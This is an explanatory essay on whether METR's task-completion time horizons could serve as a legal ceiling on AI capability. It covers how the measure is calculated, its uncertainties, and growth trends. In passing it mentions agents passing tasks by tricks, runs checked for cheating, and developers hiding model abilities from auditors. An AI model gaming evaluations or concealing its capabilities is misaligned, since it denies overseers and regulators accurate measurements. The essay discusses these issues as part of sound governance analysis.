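# Task-completion time horizons as a legal limit on AI capability

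## What is a task-completion time horizon, and why consider it for a legal limit?

A task-completion time horizon expresses an AI system's capability in units of human working time. Researchers find out how long each task in a set takes a human expert, then have the AI system try the same tasks. The time horizon is the task length, in expert time, at which they predict the system will succeed at a chosen rate. People mostly quote the 50% time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives a 50% time horizon of around 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. On this estimate, GPT-5 is as likely to fail as to succeed at a task that would take an expert that long.

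METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies the capabilities and risks of advanced AI, introduced the time-horizon measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) and still maintains it. METR doesn't build frontier models, but it has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and those companies give it access to their models.

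METR tests agents, which are AI models run with tools, inside a program that lets them take many steps towards a goal, such as writing code, running it, reading the error and trying again. The agents attempt a fixed collection of tasks called a task suite. METR has used three suites so far: TH1.0 from March 2025, the larger TH1.1 from early 2026, and TH2 from November 2026, which adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer, as Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The tasks in the first two suites come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can mark the results.

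The 50% figure is an average across tasks on which an agent's success rate varies widely. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon is therefore a rough estimate of the task length beyond which an agent fails more often than it succeeds, and a much weaker guide to whether it will complete any particular task.

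### What the hours refer to

GPT-5's time horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes describes how hard the task is. The most common mistake is to read it as how long GPT-5 can work alone before it has to stop. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Agents often write in one go the code that a person would build up by trial and error, and they need to look fewer things up. METR does not publish exact times for agents because the times vary too much with which company hosts the model and how the tester sets up the agent.

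An agent cannot raise its time horizon just by working for longer. METR counts work as a single task only if it cannot be trivially split into independent pieces. A thousand one-hour maths problems in a row are a one-hour task done a thousand times, however many days the agent spends on them. The typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts. One of the main researchers behind the measure, writing for METR in January 2026, described the 50% horizon as the amount of serial human labour that an AI can replace with a 50% success rate, and the word "serial" excludes work that is easily split into independent pieces.

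The two readings lead to different laws. If a statute limited how long an AI may run unattended, it would govern how people operate the system, and a company could avoid much of the restriction by buying faster chips. A limit on the time horizon would instead govern what the system is able to do, regardless of its speed.

A capability ceiling is a legal limit on how capable an AI system may be, whatever anyone uses it for. Many frontier developers already have safety policies that tie safeguards to measured capabilities, but these policies let a developer build a stronger model if it adds the safeguards. A ceiling would prohibit any model above the limit, regardless of safeguards. The ceiling considered here would prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, while leaving weaker systems legal. It might be written as a single rule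 that no one may build or operate a system whose 50% time horizon exceeds a set number of hours. No known law or bill contains such a rule, so it is only a candidate, and the number of hours is also an open question.

### Why people want a yardstick now

In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to "pace" automated AI development. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) takes pacing to mean controlling when AIs "above a specified capability level" get built, which requires a way to specify that level. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a joint slowdown. Six AI companies signed an accord with the White House the same month, but *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary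 agreement about internal controls, audits and board oversight. The German site KIberblick observed in *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) that the question of what to measure was still open.

The people cited here broadly agree that some limit on AI would be wise, but they have not agreed on its unit, and the proposals made in November were incompatible. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would limit the share of a company's computing power that goes into making models more capable. A pseudonymous writer, ptd (2026), in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, tied a safety commitment to a score on a general capability index. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued for perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, on which lower is better. A week later Sam Altman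 and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which welcomed shared measures but found three drawbacks in perplexity as the basis for a limit.

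### The case for hours

The time horizon's obvious advantage over rival measures is that people outside the field can understand it. ptd draws its line at 205 points on an index where a leading model of autumn 2026 scored 169. The perplexity figures for OpenAI's models differ in the second or third decimal place. A legislator voting on either number would have to take its meaning on trust, whereas most people have some idea of what a skilled programmer can do in two hours or a month. The statistician Fithian (2026) criticizes METR's method in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, but still credits it with "interpretable units".

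Time horizons are also based on how long tasks take people. Superintelligence is defined by comparison with humans, and Altman and Brockman want a limit relative to people, so a measure based on timed human work at least makes the right comparison. Perplexity doesn't include a comparison with humans. Human completion time also seems to track how difficult tasks are for AI. In a launch post with the same title as the original paper, METR reported that the models of early 2025 almost always succeeded on tasks that take people less than 4 minutes, but succeeded less than 10% of the time on tasks that take people more than about 4 hours. METR attributed this to agents having more trouble stringing many actions together than completing any single step.

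Time horizons are also easier to compare over time than scores on ordinary benchmarks. One such benchmark is MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge published in 2020. Understanding AI reports that GPT-2 scored 32.4%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. GPT-3 scored 43.9%, GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a legitimate score cannot go much above 93%, and companies have stopped reporting the results. If a legislature had written a limit in MMLU points in 2020, models would have come close to the maximum useful score within five years. A time horizon has no maximum. When agents outgrow the tasks, METR can add longer ones and keep the same unit, which is how it could put GPT-2 on the same graph as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The essay *interpreting the metr time horizons post* notes that GPT-2 barely managed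 a coherent paragraph, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, about six years later, wrote complex computer programs.

The measure also has some standing already. According to the explainer *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, the International AI Safety Report uses it as a key reference. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticizes the chart but quotes the AI Futures Project's forecasters calling it the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AIs.

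A legal limit stated in hours would be easy to explain to the public but probably just as easy to misunderstand, because readers who would never guess at the meaning of a perplexity score feel sure they know what an hour is. Newsroom America relays MIT Technology Review's judgement that people often misinterpreted the original plot, and a METR researcher complains that many readers overstate how precise the numbers are.

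### Six tests for a legal yardstick

A roughly accurate measure is good enough for forecasting, but a legal prohibition needs a better one. Most of the objections raised in the debate over perplexity apply to any metric, and they amount to six requirements. A legal measure should track the danger, produce the same result for different competent testers, work at the level where the law sets the limit, be available in time to act, resist manipulation, and keep its meaning over the years.

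Perplexity tracks the danger least well. Companies train a model first to predict text and then by reinforcement learning, which teaches it skills such as solving science problems and writing code. Pretraining loss, the form in which they report perplexity, reflects only the first stage, as Kaplan points out. The Japanese site oaoage reproduces his figures in *Anthropic の研究* (2026). Lower loss is better, so GPT-4.5, with a loss of about 0.876, looks stronger than o3, another OpenAI model, with about 0.902. But on a broader index of capability, o3 scores 149 and GPT-4.5 only 137. A legal limit at a loss of 0.89 would therefore have banned GPT-4.5 while permitting the more capable o3. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think it plausible that further training of existing base models could produce a superhuman AI researcher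 without any improvement in perplexity. The corresponding worry about the time horizon is that performance on long software tasks may not be a good proxy for whatever makes a system dangerous.

Different testers also need to get the same result, or whether a model is legal will depend on who tests it. OpenAI and Anthropic each compute loss on their own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of the two curves but not the losses themselves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that scores vary with the training data and with the way a model divides text into pieces. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fix this by building a shared dataset. Time horizons are easier to compare because one outside organisation runs the same suite on everybody's models, but they depend heavily on the figures for how long people take to do the tasks. ErnestScribbler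 (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that a systematic error in those figures as large as the ordinary spread between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A measured horizon of 10 hours could then stand for anything from about 4 hours to 23. The estimated doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, which is reassuring for forecasters, but a fixed legal limit also depends on measuring the horizon itself accurately.

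A measure can be accurate over most of its range but unreliable at the levels where a legal limit would be set. Pachocki concedes that nobody knows how low perplexity can go, while time horizons are hard to measure at the high end. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the TH1.1 suite, and a ceiling meant to stop superintelligence would presumably be well above 16 hours. TH2 contains longer tasks, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

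Perplexity has the advantage of being available earlier, because a developer can compute it on the raw pretrained model. Kaplan accepts that it helps to forecast how strong that model will be. Dean and Larsen's scheme would similarly have companies log computing work as they do it. Measuring a time horizon requires a working agent, and then at least one to two weeks of METR's time. METR publishes estimates only for models that are already public, which is of little use if the law forbids building the system in the first place. It also doesn't publish them for every public model. In spring 2026, its list of recent models without an estimate included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

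Larsen and colleagues illustrate how perplexity could be manipulated with an extremely capable model that never produces the letter Z. The model gives zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite, the worst possible score. Auditors would catch this trick, but perhaps not a subtler one. Kaplan worries that even without cheating, a cap on loss would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. A ceiling on time horizons would bring its own problem, because companies that now like to publish high scores would suddenly want low ones. It would probably also require the remedy that Larsen and colleagues suggest for perplexity, in which auditors inspect the training process and give the model extra training to bring out abilities that its maker has hidden.

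Finally, a limit may stay in law for decades, and its number should keep the same meaning throughout. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no scale of AI capability has equal units the way the Celsius scale does. When Fithian let the data determine how human time translates into difficulty for AI, he found that difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes but rose steadily elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Changes in the test itself matter at least as much. METR has changed its task suite twice in under two years, for good reasons, so a statute that set a number of hours without naming the suite would leave it unclear which test applied.

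## How is a time horizon calculated?

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) describes the calculation behind TH1.0, which METR kept almost unchanged for TH1.1. Once METR has the human times, it runs the agent on every task several times, fits a curve to the passes and failures, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

### Tasks, times and scores

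TH1.0 had 170 tasks. Of these, 97 came from HCAST, METR's collection of problems in software, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, and take people from one minute to 30 hours. Seven came from RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine learning research problems that each take an expert about 8 hours. The other 66 are single steps of programming work that take 1 to 30 seconds. Kwa and colleagues wrote these short tasks so that the graph could go back to 2019, because the oldest models, GPT-2 and GPT-3, fail all the longer ones.

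In one of the shortest tasks, the person or agent sees the file names run.sh, run.txt, run.py and run.md and picks the shell script, which takes a person about 3 seconds. In a 56-minute task, they write a Python script that converts data from one format to another, and they have to infer the conversion rules from example files. In an 8-hour task, they write custom code for a graphics processor to make a program that tests trading strategies run about 30 times faster without losing any features.

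METR hires professionals to do the tasks and times them. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that two people complete in 1 hour and 4 hours has a length of 2 hours. Where METR has no usable human time, it uses an expert's estimate. The rest of the calculation treats every task length as exact.

The agent works in the same environment as the people did, with the same instructions and tools. Its results vary between attempts, so Kwa and colleagues ran each agent about eight times per task, and METR now describes launching six runs. After staff check suspicious runs for cheating, each run counts as a pass or a fail.

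Some tasks produce a graded score, such as how fast a program runs, so METR has to choose a pass mark. For HCAST it uses the target it set for the human professionals, and for RE-Bench the average score of people who worked for 7 to 9 hours. When Kwa and colleagues averaged the graded scores instead, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was nearly 2 hours rather than about 1, because getting an average score of 50% is easier than matching a person half the time.

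### The curve

An agent typically passes nearly all the very short tasks and fails most of the very long ones, with a wide band of mixed results in between. METR summarises the pattern with a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that gives the probability of success p for a task of length t:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the agent's 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, t/h is 1 and the formula gives one half for any β. The result depends only on the ratio of t to h, so the curve can be written in terms of the logarithm of human time. Each doubling of task length divides the odds of success by the same factor, 2^β.

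Suppose an agent has a horizon of 2 hours and a β of 0.8. A 30-minute task is a quarter of the horizon, and 0.25 to the power 0.8 is about 0.33, so the predicted success rate is 1/1.33, or about 75%. On a 2-hour task it is 50%. An 8-hour task is four times the horizon, and 4 to the power 0.8 is about 3.03, so the predicted success rate is 1/4.03, or about 25%. Success declines slowly as tasks get longer. The agent has about a 2% chance of failing a task that takes a person one minute, and still has about a 10% chance of completing a 30-hour task.

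A second agent with the same 2-hour horizon but a β of 1.6 would pass about 90% of 30-minute tasks and only about 10% of 8-hour tasks. A legal limit on the 50% horizon would treat the two agents as equally capable, although the second is far more dependable on short tasks and much less likely to complete long ones.

For each agent, a computer searches for the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable. HCAST groups similar tasks into families, such as crossword puzzles of different sizes, and an agent that can do one task in a family can often do the others. METR therefore gives each task in a family of n tasks a weight of 1/√n in this search. In a family of 16, each task has a weight of 1/4, so the whole family counts as much as four unrelated tasks. Alexander Barry, writing for METR (2026), found that removing these weights changes horizons by less than 10%.

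### The confidence interval

METR uses a method called bootstrapping to estimate how much the horizon would vary with a different set of tasks. A program draws task families at random from the existing ones, allowing repeats, so some families appear more than once and others are left out. It does the same for the tasks within each family and the runs within each task, then fits a new curve and records the horizon. After thousands of rounds, the middle 95% of the recorded horizons form the confidence interval.

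For Claude Opus 4.5, released by Anthropic in November 2025, METR's first estimate was 4 hours and 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour and 49 minutes to 20 hours and 25 minutes. The upper end is so high because TH1.0 had only 14 tasks of 8 hours or more. If a round happens to omit some of the long tasks that the agent failed, it contains very little evidence of the length at which the agent stops succeeding. Thomas Kwa, writing for METR (2026), says that he has "no idea" whether the true figure is 3.5 hours or 6.5. For earlier models, the interval usually extended about a factor of two in each direction.

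With an interval this wide, who bears the burden of proof would matter more than most plausible disagreements about the limit itself. Suppose the limit were 10 hours and the interval had the same proportions as the one for Opus 4.5. If the regulator had to show, at the interval's confidence level, that a model was over the limit, it could not act until the measured horizon reached about 26 hours. If the developer instead had to show that its model was under the limit, the developer would have to stop at a measured horizon of about 2 hours and 20 minutes.

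The interval also omits some sources of error, such as uncertainty about the human times. ErnestScribbler added that uncertainty to the calculation and found that intervals widened by 14%, which is fairly small next to the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. Barry considers that choice the main source of uncertainty. When he recalculated the horizons without the public tasks, which make up about 15% of TH1.1, most models' horizons changed by 5–10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours and 59 minutes to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Nearly all of that drop came from only five tasks, the RE-Bench tasks in TH1.1. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and Barry thinks the scores are legitimate because Opus 4.6 also does well on similar optimisation problems elsewhere.

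Much of the error is common to all models, because an unusually hard set of tasks lowers every horizon at once. METR can therefore rank two models with more confidence than it can estimate either one's horizon in hours, though Kwa still sees little point in caring about a 10% lead. This doesn't make a legal limit in hours more reliable, because such a limit compares a model with a fixed number. Some of the shared error would cancel if the law instead prohibited any model stronger than a named reference model tested on the same tasks. But the reference model would have to stay available for testing, and the limit would lose some of the plain meaning that makes hours attractive.

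### From TH1.0 to TH1.1

METR (2026) released TH1.1 in January, adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and revising another 53, for a total of 228. The removals and revisions mostly dealt with confusing instructions, faulty scoring, or tasks that an agent could pass by a trick. The number of tasks lasting 8 hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had actual human times for only five of them and relied on estimates for the rest.

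The longer suite narrowed the interval for Opus 4.5 to between 2 hours 50 minutes and 12 hours 9 minutes. If intervals kept the same proportions around the estimate, a regulator enforcing a 10-hour ceiling could prove a breach at a measured horizon of about 19 hours or more, and a developer could prove compliance at about 4.4 hours or less. The gap between those thresholds is clearly smaller than before, but still large.

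METR's estimates for the models themselves moved too, some of them by a lot:

| Model | 50% horizon on TH1.0 | 50% horizon on TH1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 5.4 min | 3.5 min | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 min | 3.6 min | −57% |
| o3 | 94 min | 121 min | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 min | 214 min | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 320 min | +11% |

All the new figures fell within or close to the old intervals, so for research purposes they count as agreement. But under a law with a 3-hour ceiling, GPT-5 would have been legal on TH1.0 and illegal on TH1.1, even though OpenAI hadn't changed it. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, which it calls a natural result of updating the suite without rigid rules for selecting tasks. METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models with earlier figures, partly because companies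 had withdrawn some of the others. Regulators could face the same problem if they needed to convert old test results to a new suite.

At the same time, METR switched the software that runs the tests from its own system, Vivaria, to Inspect, an open-source system from the UK AI Security Institute. To isolate the effect of the switch, it ran five models on the old tasks under both systems. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 minutes under Vivaria to 164 under Inspect, while o3's fell from 94 to 78. METR found a statistically significant difference in scores only for o3 and GPT-4o, which did slightly better under Vivaria. Sonnet 4.5's rise of a third may therefore have been chance, since testing the same model twice on the same tasks can give noticeably different results.

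### How the shape of the curve moves the result

A curve with only two parameters cannot fit the results on short and long tasks separately. Kwa admits that a more flexible curve would be better in principle. METR kept the simple one because people can understand it, there were too few tasks to support many more parameters, and producing the results and intervals already takes around 300,000 fits.

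The drawback is that failures on very easy tasks can raise an agent's horizon. Opus 4.6 occasionally fails tasks that should be trivial for it. A steep curve would give such failures a probability near zero, so the fitting procedure produces a flatter curve, which falls to 50% at a longer task length. Barry tested the effect by editing the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The edited agent did at least as well as the real one on every task, yet its 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9. A 10-hour legal limit would therefore have prohibited the real agent but allowed the better, edited one.

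This problem is worst for the strongest agents, the ones a ceiling would affect. Few tasks are longer than their horizons, and none in TH1.1 is longer than 30 hours, so the long end of the curve depends heavily on results at the short end. Barry tried other reasonable curves, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%. A logistic curve with the same β for every agent best predicted results on task families left out of the fit, and it puts Opus 4.6 at a little over 8 hours instead of 12. Most of these alternatives stay within METR's confidence intervals, but a company close to a legal limit would have a strong reason to argue for one of them.

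METR also corrected a mistake in this part of the calculation. Its code used regularisation, a common technique that penalises extreme parameter values. Here it penalised large values of β, which made every curve slightly flatter than the data justified. This raised the 50% horizons of strong models and tended to lower those of weak ones. METR effectively removed the penalty on 3 March 2026, and the horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, while those of earlier models changed less. The figure of 11 hours and 59 minutes for Opus 4.6, then the highest of any model, includes this correction.

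Kwa and colleagues checked the effect of regularisation in the original paper and found that it barely changed the long-run growth trend. Under a fixed ceiling, though, a shift of a fifth in its estimated time horizon could determine whether a model is legal. A statute would at least need a procedure for correcting published figures and a rule for companies that delayed or withdrew a model because of a wrong figure.

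### Is each tenfold step equally hard?

METR's formula assumes that each tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans adds the same amount of difficulty. Fithian found that difficulty stays flat between 2 and 30 minutes, which contradicts this assumption. He and his Berkeley colleague Drew Nguyen fitted two statistical models to METR's data on 26 AIs and the 228 tasks of TH1.1, and published the analysis in October 2026.

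Their simpler model replaces the straight line with a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces, which can flatten or steepen to fit the data but never turn downwards. All 26 AIs share one spline, which converts human minutes into difficulty for AIs. METR had also tried splines, but it fitted a separate one to each agent, and these didn't beat the logistic curve.

The other model uses item response theory, the statistical method behind many standardised exams, which infers a question's difficulty from who answers it correctly. Each task gets its own difficulty, which can be higher or lower than the time humans take would suggest, and tasks in the same family can deviate together. The model also accounts for repeated runs of one agent on one task being less informative than independent runs would be. If the runs were independent, about 60% of the sets of runs should have been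 all passes or all failures, but 83% were, so a sixth or eighth attempt often adds little.

Both models show the flat stretch, which may be partly due to how people spend their time. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of the human attempts and found that, on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent 25% to 75% of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. This makes a task longer without making it much harder for an AI.

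The evidence for the flat stretch is good, though it mostly concerns older systems. Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly hid a fifth of the task families, fitted their two models to the rest, and predicted the hidden results. On average, both predicted better than the logistic curve on all 12 measures of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from GPT-4-era AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and a few of these AIs' horizons moved outside METR's published intervals. For the strongest AIs, the old and new curves are nearly the same, so this finding gives little reason to doubt the recent figures.

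A limit stated in human time would have worked badly in the flat stretch. By Nguyen and Fithian's estimates, an AI with a 15-minute horizon is only slightly more capable than one with a 4-minute horizon. If a legislature had set a 10-minute limit in 2023, a modest improvement could have taken a model from comfortably under the limit to well over it.

Difficulty may also be nearly flat at lengths that matter more than 10 minutes, which nobody would propose as a limit today. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that the roughly straight line will continue for tasks beyond the current range. If difficulty is nearly flat around a ceiling of 500 hours, for example, a small advance could take an AI from far below the ceiling to far above it with hardly any warning. If difficulty rises steeply there, a developer could make large gains in capability while its measured horizon barely moved,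 and remain within the law. In either case, requiring companies to notify a regulator at one tenth of the limit would give a margin of unknown size.

Lawmakers could avoid the conversion to hours and set the limit on the ability score from item response theory. Nguyen and Fithian found that these scores, once rescaled, match METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than their own recalculated horizons do. METR's numbers may therefore measure ability on these tasks well even where the hours are slightly wrong.

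An ability score has no unit that a legislator could picture, though. Each task's difficulty is also estimated from the results of all the AIs together, so one company's score can change when a rival's model joins the data, which is a drawback for a legal limit. Kwa and colleagues at METR avoid this by fitting each agent separately, so a company's horizon depends only on its own model and the tasks. To use their method in a law, testers would need enough tasks both shorter and longer than the limit to see how steeply difficulty rises around it.

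## How fast has the horizon grown, and how soon would a fixed limit be reached?

In March 2025 METR estimated that the longest measured time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Estimates that start in 2023 or 2024 give shorter doubling times, and the newest figure, from November 2026, is about 3.6 months. A seven-month doubling time multiplies the horizon by about 3.3 in a year, and a 3.6-month doubling time by about 10. A legislature setting a limit in hours would need to know which rate to expect.

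To find the doubling time, METR plots each model's horizon against its release date, on a scale where every doubling takes up the same height, and fits a straight line. If the line holds, a horizon of H hours grows to H × 2^(t/D) after t months, where D is the doubling time in months. Fithian and Nguyen point out that METR doesn't use release dates to calculate the horizons, so the exponential growth is a finding rather than an assumption. They object to the conversion to hours but don't challenge the growth.

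### Successive estimates

The original estimate covered models from GPT-2 in 2019 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025. When METR released TH1.1 in January 2026, it calculated the doubling time again for several periods and for both suites:

| Models released | Task suite | Doubling time | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | TH1.0 | 196 days | 162–223 days |
| 2019–2025 | TH1.1, with TH1.0 figures for models before 2023 | 197 days | none given |
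| 2023–2025 | TH1.0 | 165 days | 129–211 days |
| 2023–2025 | TH1.1 | 131 days | 107–161 days |
| 2024–2025 | TH1.0 | 109 days | none given |
| 2024–2025 | TH1.1 | 89 days | none given |

Of the 33 models with TH1.0 results, 17 were state of the art at release, compared with 11 of the 14 with TH1.1 results. METR rounds the long-run doubling time of 196 days to seven months, though it is closer to six and a half. The doubling time barely changes on the new suite, partly because METR reused the old horizons for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

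The estimated doubling time depends more on the starting year than on the task suite. On TH1.0, leaving out models from before 2024 cuts it from 196 days to 109. Switching to TH1.1 shortens that by roughly a fifth, and shortens the doubling time since 2023 by about the same proportion. METR attributes the change in the trend since 2023 to lower horizons for GPT-4 and higher ones for recent models such as GPT-5. Both suites show the speed-up, so the new tasks did not create it. The estimates since 2024 deserve the least confidence, though, because they rest on the fewest models.

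Other estimates from the same period put growth a little slower. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first part of 2025. He concluded that progress in 2025 was perhaps 50% faster than it had been historically.

The 3.6-month figure comes from the METR report that introduced TH2 (Kinniment et al., 20 November 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays it from the news site The Information, along with the finding that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. The figure is about 110 days, which is almost the same as the TH1.0 rate since 2024 and slower than the TH1.1 rate. The suites differ, so the comparison is loose, but the faster growth that began around 2024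 seems to have continued at about the same pace.

Other benchmarks also suggest that progress sped up in 2024. The research group Epoch AI found a clear acceleration in several measures of AI capability at about the time companies released the first reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Epoch AI warns that its measures lean towards programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer and reinforcement learning works best. Progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check. METR's first two suites have the same bias, so a law based on the recent doubling time would rely on a rate measured on technical work that a program can check.

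### Why the slope is firmer than any one horizon

The horizons of individual models are much less certain than the trend through them. All the figures in the table below come from TH1.1 except the last, for GPT-6 Astra, which comes from TH2 by way of Faisal. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 includes METR's March 2026 correction, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports its interval. The rows above Claude Opus 4.6 date from January, before the correction, so those for recent models are probably somewhat too high.

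| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | March 2023 | 3.5 min | 1.6–6.9 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 h | 32 min–1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min–3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min–8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min–12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 h 59 min | 5 h 18 min–66 h |
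| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about a work week | none given |

From GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, the horizon grew about 205-fold in just under 35 months, which is 7.7 doublings, or one every 4.5 months. If Opus 4.6's true horizon was 6 hours, half METR's estimate, there were 6.7 doublings, or one every 5.2 months. If it was 24 hours, twice the estimate, there were 8.7 doublings, or one every 4 months. A fourfold difference in Opus 4.6's horizon therefore changes the doubling time by less than a third, because the total growth since GPT-4 is so large.

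Kwa, writing for METR, said for the same reason that it hardly matters whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or 3 seconds. Errors that affect every task equally matter even less. If the people METR hired all took twice as long as a typical expert would, correcting for this would halve every horizon but leave the doubling time unchanged. This explains why ErnestScribbler found doubling times much steadier than the horizons themselves.

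An error that grows with task length does change the slope of the trend line. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have introduced one by giving the harder tasks to stronger people, though he couldn't test this. Those people would finish sooner, so the hard tasks would look shorter than they should, and growth would look slower than it was. Most sceptics worry about the opposite error, which would make growth look faster than it was.

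### Could badly timed tasks explain the speed-up?

METR relies on estimated human times for most of its longest tasks. Kwa credits his colleague Tom Cunningham with the point that if those estimates are systematically too high or too low, METR could be misjudging how much growth accelerated in 2025. Overestimates seem more likely. Barry, writing for METR, notes that extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated, so the tasks that look longest are probably somewhat shorter. To estimate the effect, he added more noise to the task lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This suggested that the strongest models' horizons are about 30% too high, though he could not rule out anything from zero to 60%.

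A reduction of that size would not remove the acceleration. Cutting Opus 4.6's horizon by 30% lengthens the doubling time since GPT-4 from 4.5 months to 4.8, and cutting it by 60% lengthens it to 5.5. If growth since GPT-4 had followed the old seven-month trend, Opus 4.6's horizon would be about 1 hour and 50 minutes. Even starting from the top of GPT-4's interval, that trend would put Opus 4.6's horizon at about 3.6 hours, well below the bottom of Opus 4.6's interval. Poor timing may account for part of the acceleration, but probably not most of it.

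Other definitions of the horizon are much more sensitive to assumptions. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* defines it as the task length at which AI and people succeed equally often, which produces the absurd figure in the title. If well-motivated people would do about twice as well as METR's participants did on the longest tasks, the same definition gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 35.9 minutes, but the projected date for AI to reach human level moves only from early 2026 to late 2026. As with METR's own measure, the timing of the tasks affects the horizon far more than it affects the dates.

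### Exponential or faster?

In its 2025 paper, METR compared an exponential curve with a linear trend, which adds the same number of minutes every month, and a hyperbolic trend, which speeds up until it reaches infinity on a particular date. The exponential fitted much better than either for models released between early 2019 and March 2025. METR also rejects a logistic trend, which would level off, because it has seen no sign of slowing. The early part of a logistic curve looks just like an exponential, so small differences in the data would produce very different predictions of where it levels off.

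This comparison ended just as the fast period was beginning. A single straight line fits the 2019–2025 data slightly worse on the new suite than on the old one, and two exponentials with a bend around 2024 may describe the history better than either one exponential or a curve that keeps steepening. The bend also appears in Nguyen and Fithian's ability scores, which don't depend on the conversion to hours, so it doesn't seem to be a side effect of that conversion.

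Still, Kwa makes a good argument that growth must eventually become faster than exponential. No task that people can finish would be too long for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do whatever people can. Its horizon would therefore be infinite, which an exponential curve never reaches.

Cotra suggests how this might happen. Several people can't usefully share an hour of debugging, because each step depends on the last. They can divide a month of programming fairly well, and projects that take years nearly always consist of smaller pieces. If very long projects are mostly collections of shorter tasks, an AI that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of any size, with some copies managing and others doing the work. Cotra thinks this probably won't work completely, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole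 might take two months. But AI agents are cheap and patient enough to keep far more detailed records than human teams do, so the approach might work for a large share of software.

Growth could also speed up if AI does more of the research that produces better AI. The most direct evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (interval roughly 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's contribution to the research probably explained most of the difference. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

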